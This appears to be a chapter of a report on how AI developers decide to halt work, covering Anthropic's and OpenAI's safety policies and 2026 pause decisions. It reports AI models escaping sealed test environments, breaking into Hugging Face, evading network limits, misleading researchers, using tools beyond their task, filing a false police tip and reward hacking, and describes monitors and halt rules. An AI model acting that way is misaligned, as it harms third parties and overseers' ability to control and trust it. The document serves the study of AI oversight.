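It is hard to find out whether a model has crossed the threshold. The ideal experiment would give novices the model and some equipment and see whether they produced a weapon, but nobody can run it. Researchers can have novices work with a harmless germ instead, but this is slow and expensive. Most tests are much simpler, such as a set of biology questions, and are deliberately easier than the real task. A model that fails them would almost certainly make a poor weapons adviser, but passing shows only that a model can answer biology questions, which is weak evidence that it is dangerous.

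Karnofsky's remedy is to leave a buffer by acting when tests suggest that the dangerous ability is near. Michael Wara gave the power companies the same advice about wind.

### What the early policies promised

Three companies had detailed policies by mid-2024, and Karnofsky compared what they had promised.

| Company | When work would stop |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It would pause release and development as needed until the required safeguards were in place |
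| OpenAI | It would release a model only if the risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower |
| Google DeepMind | If a model reached a test threshold before safeguards were ready, it would put work on hold or add other protocols |

Google DeepMind's policy allowed the company to stop or follow other protocols, one of which was a more precise test, so it could comply by testing again instead of stopping. The policy also set thresholds but left the company to decide case by case which safeguards each one required.

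By then, sixteen companies had announced that they would produce similar frameworks. They agreed that, in extreme cases, they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Karnofsky warned that nobody should expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that regulation would have to follow. The primer also suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause, releasing a company from its promise if a rival that had made no such promise was about to build a more capable model.

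### Safeguards brought forward in May 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required higher levels for more capable models. ASL-3 was mainly for models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. The company described its planned ASL-3 protections in October 2024 and put them into effect for the relevant models in May 2025. The protections included *classifiers*, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers.

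Anthropic (2026) explained that some models had clearly come close to its thresholds, but that it was unsure whether they had passed them. In those cases it brought in the safeguards as a precaution.

Anthropic acted on evidence weaker than what airline crews usually ignore, probably largely because the cost was low. The company described the ASL-3 safeguards as reasonably cheap for its business, and it could keep selling its models with the safeguards in place. By the break-even rule, a cheap precaution is worth taking even if the danger is improbable. The policy had also given staff time to prepare. They worked on the safeguards because a future release might depend on them, an effect Anthropic calls a "forcing function".

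That is the company's own account, and without a policy it might still have built the same classifiers for fear of a scandal. But it had named the danger, the threshold and the general kind of protection in advance, and what it built matched them fairly closely. This is reasonable evidence that a written trigger can lead a company to add safeguards sooner, but it doesn't show that a trigger can make a company stop.

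Anthropic also adjusted the ASL-3 security standard in the month it came into force, and called the revision minor. From 14 May 2025, when version 2.2 of the policy took effect, the standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders or insiders under pressure from a state, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). Previously, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under state pressure.

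Something similar had happened in 2024. Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found lapses, including a round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline. The next version of the policy allowed six months. Anthropic argued that rushing makes tests worse, and the three-day delay probably made no difference to anyone's safety. Anthropic also deserves credit for publishing the lapses. But both times, the company was free to loosen a rule it had to follow, and the experiments on self-set stopping rules give reason to distrust that arrangement.

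### The pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, describes what changed.

| | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If required safeguards are not ready | Pause development and release | No pledge to pause |
| Protecting model weights from state-backed thieves | A commitment by Anthropic for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
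| Starting point for future safeguards | Strict, but Anthropic may relax them if rivals lag | Less strict, but Anthropic will add to them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead |
| Model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher | Anthropic must explain how it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | No threshold at this level |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain at least ASL-3 protection against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals did. It also began publishing *Risk Reports* every three to six months, in which it assesses the overall danger from its models. Separately, it publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it describes as public but non-binding.

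The new starting point in version 3.0 shifts the burden of proof. Somebody at Anthropic who wanted weaker protection used to have to show that competitors were careless, but now somebody who wants stronger protection has to show that competitors have adopted it or that Anthropic is well ahead. When the evidence about rivals is unclear, the policy therefore favours carrying on, whereas it used to favour caution.

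Anthropic made the change partly because its thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not establish that the risk was high. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and developers have more powerful models by the time such studies finish. Karnofsky had more or less predicted this problem when he described the tests.

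The threshold for automated research had also become hard to judge. On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do all the work of an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model without waiting to be sure whether the threshold had been crossed. Version 3.0 then removed the threshold. Crossing it would not by itself have forced a halt, because the policy asked for a written argument about risk. If Anthropic could not make that argument, it would have had to address its pledge to pause.

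Ambiguous evidence was only part of why Anthropic dropped the pledge. In 2025, the company had already dealt with an ambiguous threshold by acting as if its models had crossed it. In 2026, it complained mainly that uncertain results would not persuade other companies or governments to act with it. The higher safety levels were also much more expensive to meet. The research organisation RAND had described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible", and thought it would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in by the time models became so dangerous, but they had moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness and growth. The company considered defining the higher levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

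In May 2025, precaution only required adding classifiers to a product that stayed on sale. At the higher levels, it might have required stopping work for as long as the safeguards remained out of reach. Anthropic revised the rule and removed the trigger before any model had reached those levels, so it never failed to carry out a halt that was due. A compliance rate would therefore not count the revision as a failure.

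### A broken promise or an honest correction

Some critics lost trust in Anthropic over the change. Williams and Freund report that these critics complained the company had let its pledge look more binding than it was. The pledge had always contained an escape clause. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In the second, the clause applied if any developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. This much broader exception was in a footnote, and many people continued to believe that the company had promised to stop. People still disagree about how strong the promise was.

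Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, acknowledges that its biggest change was moving away from the implied pledge. The defence is that a careful company that paused alone would fall behind, lose its ability to do safety research and leave the lead to less responsible developers. Anthropic also argued that the old rule had given it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would mean very expensive safeguards or a pause.

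Williams and Freund first reacted negatively but became more favourable as they studied the details. They think Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, keep the pledge and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop the pledge and explain why. They prefer the last because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

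But a pledge can influence a company even if outsiders doubt that the company will keep it. As Williams and Freund point out, releasing a model in open breach of the old policy would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. A Risk Report that admits the danger is too high and then justifies a release would probably attract less. Anthropic removed much of this public pressure on itself when it withdrew the pledge.

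The argument about incentives is harder to dismiss. A severe consequence gives a trigger its force, but it also gives the people interpreting the tests a reason to conclude that the trigger hasn't been met. Removing the consequence is one way to get more honest interpretations. Another is to have someone else interpret the tests, which would keep the consequence in place. Version 3.0 did little to give that job to others. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and that outside review is mandatory only in narrow circumstances. In April 2026, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

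In November 2026, one of the remaining thresholds was met. It covers AI that doubles the rate of AI progress, compressing two years of advances at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had reached this point, basing this on what it expected of future models, not on what it had seen in current ones. Under version 3.0, meeting the threshold mainly committed Anthropic to pursuing the relevant goals in its roadmap.

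This can support arguments both for and against dropping the pledge to pause. Anthropic declared the threshold early, based on a forecast, and might have been reluctant to do so if the declaration had threatened its research. But the declaration came less than nine months after Anthropic dropped the pledge, so the revision could have mattered very soon. It is impossible to know whether the old policy would have led to a halt, since Anthropic might have had adequate safeguards ready. Version 3.1 had made clear that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, but any company can do that without a policy, so the clarification is not a precommitment.

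Version 3.0 also dropped all mention of cyber operations, which Anthropic had previously kept under assessment without making them a formal category. Anthropic gave no reason. Williams and Freund suggest that it may have come to think such attacks were unlikely to be catastrophic. By August, Anthropic had found that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Those break-ins were not catastrophes, but they involved a risk the policy no longer mentioned, much as PG&E's shutoff programme left out transmission lines, which therefore would have stayed on at any wind speed.

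### OpenAI's instruction to halt

OpenAI kept an explicit instruction to halt in its policy, and a model reached the relevant threshold before the company had revised it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the "High" threshold would significantly increase an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" threshold could create an unprecedented danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards during development as well. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, it must "halt further development".

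Read literally, this instruction lapses once OpenAI has written the standard, although other parts of the framework require safeguards that actually reduce the risk enough. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, in which case the instruction might never have applied. The instruction could be a sensible way to get the standard written, but it lets the company decide when its own criterion for restarting is good enough.

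The people applying the framework have a lot of discretion. Test scores and "holistic judgment" of all the evidence both inform the decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject, and a board committee oversees the decision. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version clearly better than the old one but "underspecified", and concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

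OpenAI had to apply its framework in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. It announced stricter security controls and paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet them, while other work continued. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the framework required the slowdown.

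Whether this was full compliance depends on how the rule is read. "Cannot rule out" is weaker than a finding that the model is Critical, and OpenAI could argue that its new controls were the standard the rule required it to specify. On a stricter reading, all further development should have stopped until the standard was finished. Either way, OpenAI, like Anthropic in 2025, responded to an ambiguous signal quickly and at some sacrifice, by strengthening safeguards and holding back whatever lacked them.

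Twenty-five days later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the Critical threshold and that the safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI had run tests to support both judgements, but it had also chosen the standard and decided whether it had met it, all within a month. An outside body might have agreed, but it would have had less to lose by deciding against release.

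Meanwhile, OpenAI had started to rewrite the framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) called for a broader approach that would cover training as well as release. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate document explaining how it would meet new legal requirements, which still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. There was also a dispute about who was left to apply the framework. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

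The rewriting may produce a stronger rule than the one it replaces. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. If OpenAI enforced this, it would have something close to a default of halting runs unless there was evidence for continuing. But the company presented the details as early guidelines and was still working on a framework to make them official.

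### Rivals as a reason to relax a rule

OpenAI's 2025 framework also has an escape clause. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

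Under the break-even rule, competition can raise the probability of danger needed to justify a halt. Suppose a halt costs $1 billion and prevents $200 billion of harm if the danger is real. Halting is worthwhile if the probability that the danger is real is above 0.5%. But if there is a 90% chance that a rival's model would cause the same harm anyway, the halt prevents only $20 billion of harm on average when the danger is real, and the break-even probability rises to 5%. A company that expects to lose its influence over safety by falling behind would also count that loss against halting, and set the trigger higher still.

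This reasoning holds only for harms that a rival's model would cause anyway. A terrorist who cannot get advice from one model may well get it from another. But if a company's model breaks into a hospital's computers during a test, the hospital is harmed whether or not competitors are careless too. The case for matching rivals is much weaker for accidents inside a company than for misuse of a product that others also sell.

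The company also has to estimate what its rivals will do, and it profits from concluding that restraint would be useless. Such forecasts could easily be distorted in the way seen in the escalation experiments. Each developer can also point to the others as the reason it can't stop, and each may be right as long as they all reason in the same way. If several had OpenAI's clause, a single reckless company might give all of them grounds to lower their standards to just above its own. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but each company would judge for itself whether the condition was met.

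Williams and Freund accept that the collective problem is real, and conclude that Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it believes its own argument. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI proposed a starting point for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026. A threshold that bound every developer would remove much of the competitive reason to relax it, provided someone other than the developers controlled the wording. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require companies to publish safety frameworks, but these requirements did not stop Anthropic from withdrawing its pledge.

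## What happened when AI companies had to decide whether to halt

By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly described several decisions they had made about whether to halt. Four of these concerned a product already in use, a large training run, a planned release and a set of internal tests. In each case the company itself decided, and most of what outsiders know comes from its own account.

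### An update that felt slightly off

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*), so even a rare harm could have affected many of them.

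The evidence before launch was mixed. The new model generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour. Users also seemed to like it in an *A/B test*, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares the results with the old version's. But some of the experienced staff who try out each model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style.

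OpenAI had no written criterion or pre-launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The tests that could block a launch mostly dealt with harm by malicious users. The company therefore had to weigh good figures against a vague impression that something was wrong. It launched the update because users had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

The figures were weaker evidence than they seemed. The update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, and the A/B test also counted these ratings. A model trained to win approval will probably do well in a test of approval, even if its answers are bad for people. The training and the test both relied on the assumption that users approve of answers that are good for them, so both could be wrong at once, like the two alarms at the chemical plant. The testers' unease was vague, but it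 did not depend on users' ratings, which was a reason to take it seriously.

Waiting a week for more tests would probably have done OpenAI little harm, because the old version was good enough to go back to. Under the break-even rule, even a modest doubt could justify the delay. But OpenAI's account doesn't show how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. If they had doubts about most updates, their unease about this one would have been much less informative.

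OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and watched the response over the weekend. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) says that users complained widely and that some reported the model supporting delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday the problem was clear to OpenAI, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

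OpenAI then promised to treat deception, hallucination (making up facts), unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". This gives testers' doubts a formal role, but the trigger criterion is incomplete because it doesn't specify how many testers must be uneasy, or how strongly.

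### OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, a model that had played no part in the break-in, because it might have Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI described those restrictions and several other halts on 18 August.

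| What OpenAI paused | What came before | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Use of its most advanced models in research systems where they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet | The break-in | Case-by-case review under new controls |
| Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements | The finding about Astra | Move to systems that met the requirements |
| Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Both | Stronger test environments and wider monitoring |
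| Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Both | Smaller runs, checks on safeguards and more evidence of alignment |

By 18 August, some research had resumed and the two-week pause was apparently over, but a significant share of the Astra work was still on hold. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work when moving projects to the more secure systems. It released the model in September as GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026).

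The largest run was also still on hold on 18 August, and OpenAI's announcement included no start date. A *restart criterion* is a condition written in advance that must be met before a halted system runs again. "More evidence of alignment" is a weak criterion because almost any reassuring result would meet it. The requirement to move Astra work to systems with specified protections was much easier to check.

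The signals also differed in how clear they were. The break-in had already happened, so OpenAI could not reasonably doubt that its models could cause harm. The evidence about Astra was a few days of preliminary results and expert judgement, but OpenAI still acted on it within a day. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release, so the government does not appear to have ordered the delay.

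OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not quantify either. It estimated that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. It also introduced stricter isolation and told staff to pause work if they cannot dismiss a serious alarm within 30 minutes.

The monitoring filled a serious gap. OpenAI had underestimated what the escaped model could do and so had not been monitoring it, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A better trigger criterion would not have helped with that model, because nobody was collecting the data needed to check it.

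OpenAI's explanations for the halts are hard to reconcile. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But in its announcement, OpenAI listed the break-in as one of two developments behind the new urgency and said the first halt came immediately after it. The Preparedness Framework does not fully explain the halts either, because its instruction to halt applies only to Critical models, while the two-week pause covered the latest models intended for release.

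The written criterion probably best explains the restrictions on Astra, and the break-in best explains the first halt. The causes of the other two can't be separated. OpenAI was also under political pressure. Several AI companies had recently disclosed security incidents, and US lawmakers were pushing harder to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), published by Rep. Lieu's office.

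### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model did not follow instructions closely enough and tried to mislead researchers about what it had done. Gangwar, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that it also used outside tools and services in ways that went beyond its task, without asking permission.

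The new model was supposed to be much better at working without human help. Deception and unauthorised actions are especially worrying in such a model, because nobody checks each step.

OpenAI acted on this signal, which came from tests before the public could use the model. Jain's "didn't quite" suggests a narrow miss. Unlike OpenAI, most of Liang's students carried on after narrowly missing a floor. But outsiders can't judge how clear the evidence was, because the "bar" might have been anything from a numerical limit to a shared impression among the testers.

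The Preparedness Framework does not cover deception as such. The decision more likely rested on the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o update, which listed deception among the problems that could block a launch. If that promise mattered, a rule written after one bad decision helped produce a better one 17 months later. This connection is only an inference. OpenAI had stronger reasons to worry about deception by September 2026 than in 2025, and that month it had disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in its models, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

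Publicity about this model does not seem to have caused the halt. The newspaper broke the story, but its article drew on an interview with Jain, so OpenAI had presumably already decided to halt. The date of that decision and how long it took are harder to establish.

OpenAI gave up the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it could have announced at its developer conference the next day. It still had plenty to sell, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two other models the week before. Afterwards it reportedly planned to focus on making future models safer. Gangwar notes that it might still release GPT-6.1 Astra later.

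### Anthropic's tests without the live internet

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Fortune reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October.

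Anthropic described this and other unintended actions on real websites in a report published on 9 October. By then it had cut live web access for internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). The cut applies to all evaluations until Anthropic can guarantee control of its *agents*, models that carry out tasks on their own, according to *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026). But *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (Prokerala, 2026), a news agency report, describes a narrower restriction on some types of access.

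It was fairly clear what the model had done, but less clear how dangerous it was. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. The White House said the company had discovered the incidents in late September, about ten weeks after the false tip. Anthropic announced the restriction roughly two weeks later, so most of the delay came before the company noticed the problem.

No written criterion seems to have required the halt. Anthropic had already made narrower halts that summer, after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

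The company resumed its own cyber evaluations after adding a classifier that blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers could resume if they followed a list of required practices, such as checking before each test that the environment was sealed. Most training also resumed, but training in some high-risk environments had to wait for a manual review. People could check whether these conditions had been met.

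A "guarantee" of control would be much harder to provide. If Anthropic applies that standard literally, it may never be able to reconnect its tests to the internet. Otherwise, it will have to choose a lower standard while its researchers want internet access restored. Experience with self-set stopping rules suggests that writing down the lower standard beforehand would be better.

The October halt was broader than the summer ones, even though the harm was milder. This may be because the halt cost Anthropic little, as it could keep training and selling its models. Tests without the live internet are less realistic, though, and may miss some bad behaviour. Anthropic also said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

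### Written criteria and visible harm

The four cases look less alike side by side than the word "pause" suggests.

| | GPT-4o update | OpenAI's summer pauses | GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Testers' unease, then users' complaints | A break-in and early results on Astra | Deception and unauthorised actions in tests | Unintended actions on real websites |
| Ambiguity | High before launch, low after | Low for the break-in, high for Astra | Hard to judge from outside | Low about events, higher about danger |
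| Written criterion | None for sycophancy | Yes for Astra | A safety "bar" | None reported |
| Time to act | Two days after full release | One day after the finding about Astra | Before release | About two weeks after discovery |
| Main cost | Loss of an update | Delayed research and more computing | Loss of a planned launch | Less realistic tests |
| Change afterwards | Behaviour can block a launch | Stricter isolation and monitoring | More work on the safety of future models | Changes to training |

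The GPT-4o rollback and Anthropic's October restriction both followed visible harm or complaints, and no written criterion seems to have required either. Publicity probably mattered more for the GPT-4o rollback. Anthropic found its incidents itself and told the police about the false tip, but it may have acted partly because it knew the public would soon hear about the incidents.

The restrictions on Astra are the best evidence that a written criterion caused a halt. OpenAI had named the danger years earlier, and it acted at once even though the evidence was uncertain and Astra had caused no known harm. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence because the standard is less clear.

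But both decisions came after the break-in at Hugging Face. A company that has just seen one of its models attack a real business may take its own rules more seriously, much as PG&E became far more willing to cut the power after the Camp Fire. The break-in may have made OpenAI willing to act, and the criterion may have determined what it restricted. The best test would be a company that had to apply a costly criterion with no recent incident and no lawmakers watching.

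In June 2025, as its models neared the High threshold for biological risk, OpenAI strengthened safeguards, expanded testing and consulted outside experts, by its own account in August 2026. This supports the idea that a threshold can prompt action without an incident. But the threshold did not require OpenAI to stop development, so the episode is little evidence of whether it would have.

Each halt was also partial. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some releases and paused some work, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (August 2026) reported that "neither is stopping". Neither company had to take its main product off the market. The cases therefore provide evidence about delaying a launch or restricting research, but almost none about whether a company would give up most of its income because of an ambiguous signal.

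### Decisions that stay inside the company

Companies usually have no reason to publish a decision to continue, and they may not publish a halt either. In August 2026, Anthropic told Axios that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days after the article appeared, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by then, so the pause was probably under way when Axios published the article.

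The same post described earlier halts. In February, staff noticed that a model in training was writing notes to a "reviewer" nobody had mentioned and kept adding disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic treated both as signs of *reward hacking*, or earning rewards without doing the task properly. It discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier version.

In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its main training environments for about a month. It was producing environments faster than it could check them, and it had accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which might teach them to hide that reasoning. Staff found problems in more than 10% of the environments during the freeze, and each repaired environment had to pass a new review before Anthropic could use it for training again.

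That same spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had met them by early summer. Anthropic made these decisions because of what its own staff had seen, before the public incidents of July.

The famous cases could make visible harm seem more important to decisions to halt than it is, because outsiders can easily find a halt that follows a public scandal but may never learn of one that follows an odd comment in a model's code. However, Anthropic chose which of its internal halts to describe, and it did so while defending its safety record.

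Selective publication can also make a company look much more willing to halt than it is. Suppose a company receives 50 ambiguous warnings in a year, halts after 10 of them and carries on after the other 40. It publishes six of the halts and one decision to carry on that went badly. The public sees a company that halted in six of seven cases, or 86%, when the true rate is 20%.

Of the four cases, only the GPT-4o launch includes a published decision to carry on, and OpenAI published it because the result was bad. Outsiders hear even less about launches that somebody wanted to stop but that caused no problems. Without that information, they cannot calculate how often testers' doubts were justified or how many halts were unnecessary.

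Anthropic has described a smaller version of this decision, whether to stop using individual training environments. Its automated monitors flagged some environments as flawed, and human reviewers dismissed some of those flags as false positives. The wrong dismissals left flawed environments in use for longer than they should have been. Anthropic said it was tightening the rules for dismissing flags, but it didn't report how many the reviewers had dismissed or how many of those dismissals were right.

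The companies also choose how to explain the decisions they publish. While lawmakers were considering new rules, OpenAI presented its two-week pause as evidence that it was "pacing model development", as Fortune reports. The explanation may be true, but a company benefits from attributing a halt to careful policy rather than fear. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement who argued for carrying on, what else leaders considered, or whether they would have halted without the incident.

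Outside investigators could fill some of these gaps. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examine transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks. The investigation is about the incidents, so it may not show how the company usually responds to warnings. To find that out, an investigator would need to examine every serious warning over a fixed period, including those after which nothing happened and work continued.

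## Writing a halt procedure for a deployed AI system

OpenAI and Anthropic decided most of their halts case by case. In 2026, OpenAI began publishing standing rules for halts, some with time limits. The rules cover models that OpenAI is training, testing or using internally, so a company writing a halt procedure for a product with paying customers has to adapt them.

### The rules OpenAI has published

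| What sets off the halt | What should happen | What the rule covers |
|---|---|---|
| Staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false | Staff pause the activity | Reinforcement learning and tests in which capable models use tools, and all use of Astra with tools |
| Nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time | Training pauses automatically | Frontier training runs |
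| A senior reviewer vetoes a training run | The run does not go ahead | Frontier training runs |
| Monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet | The work stops automatically | Research on frontier models |

The 30-minute rule dates from August, when OpenAI also announced its pause in training. A likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers an alert to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI says they are "expected to pause the activity" if they cannot "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is false. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the process is "immediately halted", but that would be a stronger rule, because OpenAI's wording still leaves somebody to decide to pause.

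The rules on unacknowledged alerts and vetoes come from early guidelines that OpenAI published in late September and was still putting into practice. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for a Chinese financial news site, describes the procedure. Before starting or continuing a run, the training team explains in writing why it is safe. A colleague then writes a report looking for flaws in the argument, and the team has to answer it. The senior reviewers include a head of research or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the run. If somebody later finds a problem that undermines the argument, such as a new security hole, OpenAI should immediately start a plan for pausing every affected run.

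The rule about reaching the internet appears in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on a document that OpenAI published in November.

OpenAI is less specific about products already on sale. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its duties under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and outlines an incident response plan. Under the plan, staff judge how severe an incident is, contain it if necessary, look for its root cause and make any legally required report to the authorities on time. The section on incidents gives no time limit for a halt, so OpenAI apparently thinks a developer can meet its duties under the Act and the code without publishing one.

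The framework does offer a good starting point for trigger criteria. When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk, it records its reasons and foreseeable conditions under which those reasons "may no longer hold". A company could turn each condition into a trigger criterion. Suppose it sells an AI agent that does accounting for other businesses, and it released the agent because in tests the agent never sent files outside a customer's own systems. If the agent later appears to have done so, the halt procedure should start.

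### How a deadline deals with doubt

One night, an alert shows that the accounting agent has sent a customer's files to an unfamiliar address. The agent might be leaking data, or the customer might have a new backup service. Under an ordinary rule, staff have to decide whether the agent is dangerous before they stop it, and they could argue about that until morning. With a default to halt and a 30-minute limit, they stop the agent unless someone shows within 30 minutes that the transfer was harmless. The alert is still ambiguous, but the trigger for halting is now the time that has passed without an answer, which anyone can measure.

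Feldman and Wong's experiments suggest that the deadline is useful only if staff need more than a signature to clear an alert. A guess such as "It's probably the backup service" should therefore not clear the alert, but a check showing that the customer owns the address should. The company can list in advance what evidence clears each common type of alert.

Acknowledging an alert is not enough to halt a system. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful question and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

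If the 30-minute rule covered that run, the halt came about two hours late. A rule that pauses training only when nobody acknowledges an alert would not have helped, because somebody acknowledged this one almost at once. The countdown to a halt should continue until somebody has shown that the alert is false. The procedure should also assign somebody to check that the system has stopped, since staff may otherwise assume that the automatic halt worked.

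OpenAI's rule for a model that has reached the internet from a sealed environment includes no waiting period. This makes sense because such a model has clearly broken out, whereas a deadline is for alerts that may turn out to be harmless.

### What to stop and what to run instead

The accounting company does not have to choose between carrying on and shutting everything down. It could stop:

- a feature, such as the agent's ability to send files
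- a group of customers, such as those using a newly added connection to banks
- a model version, if the model itself seems to be misbehaving
- the whole service

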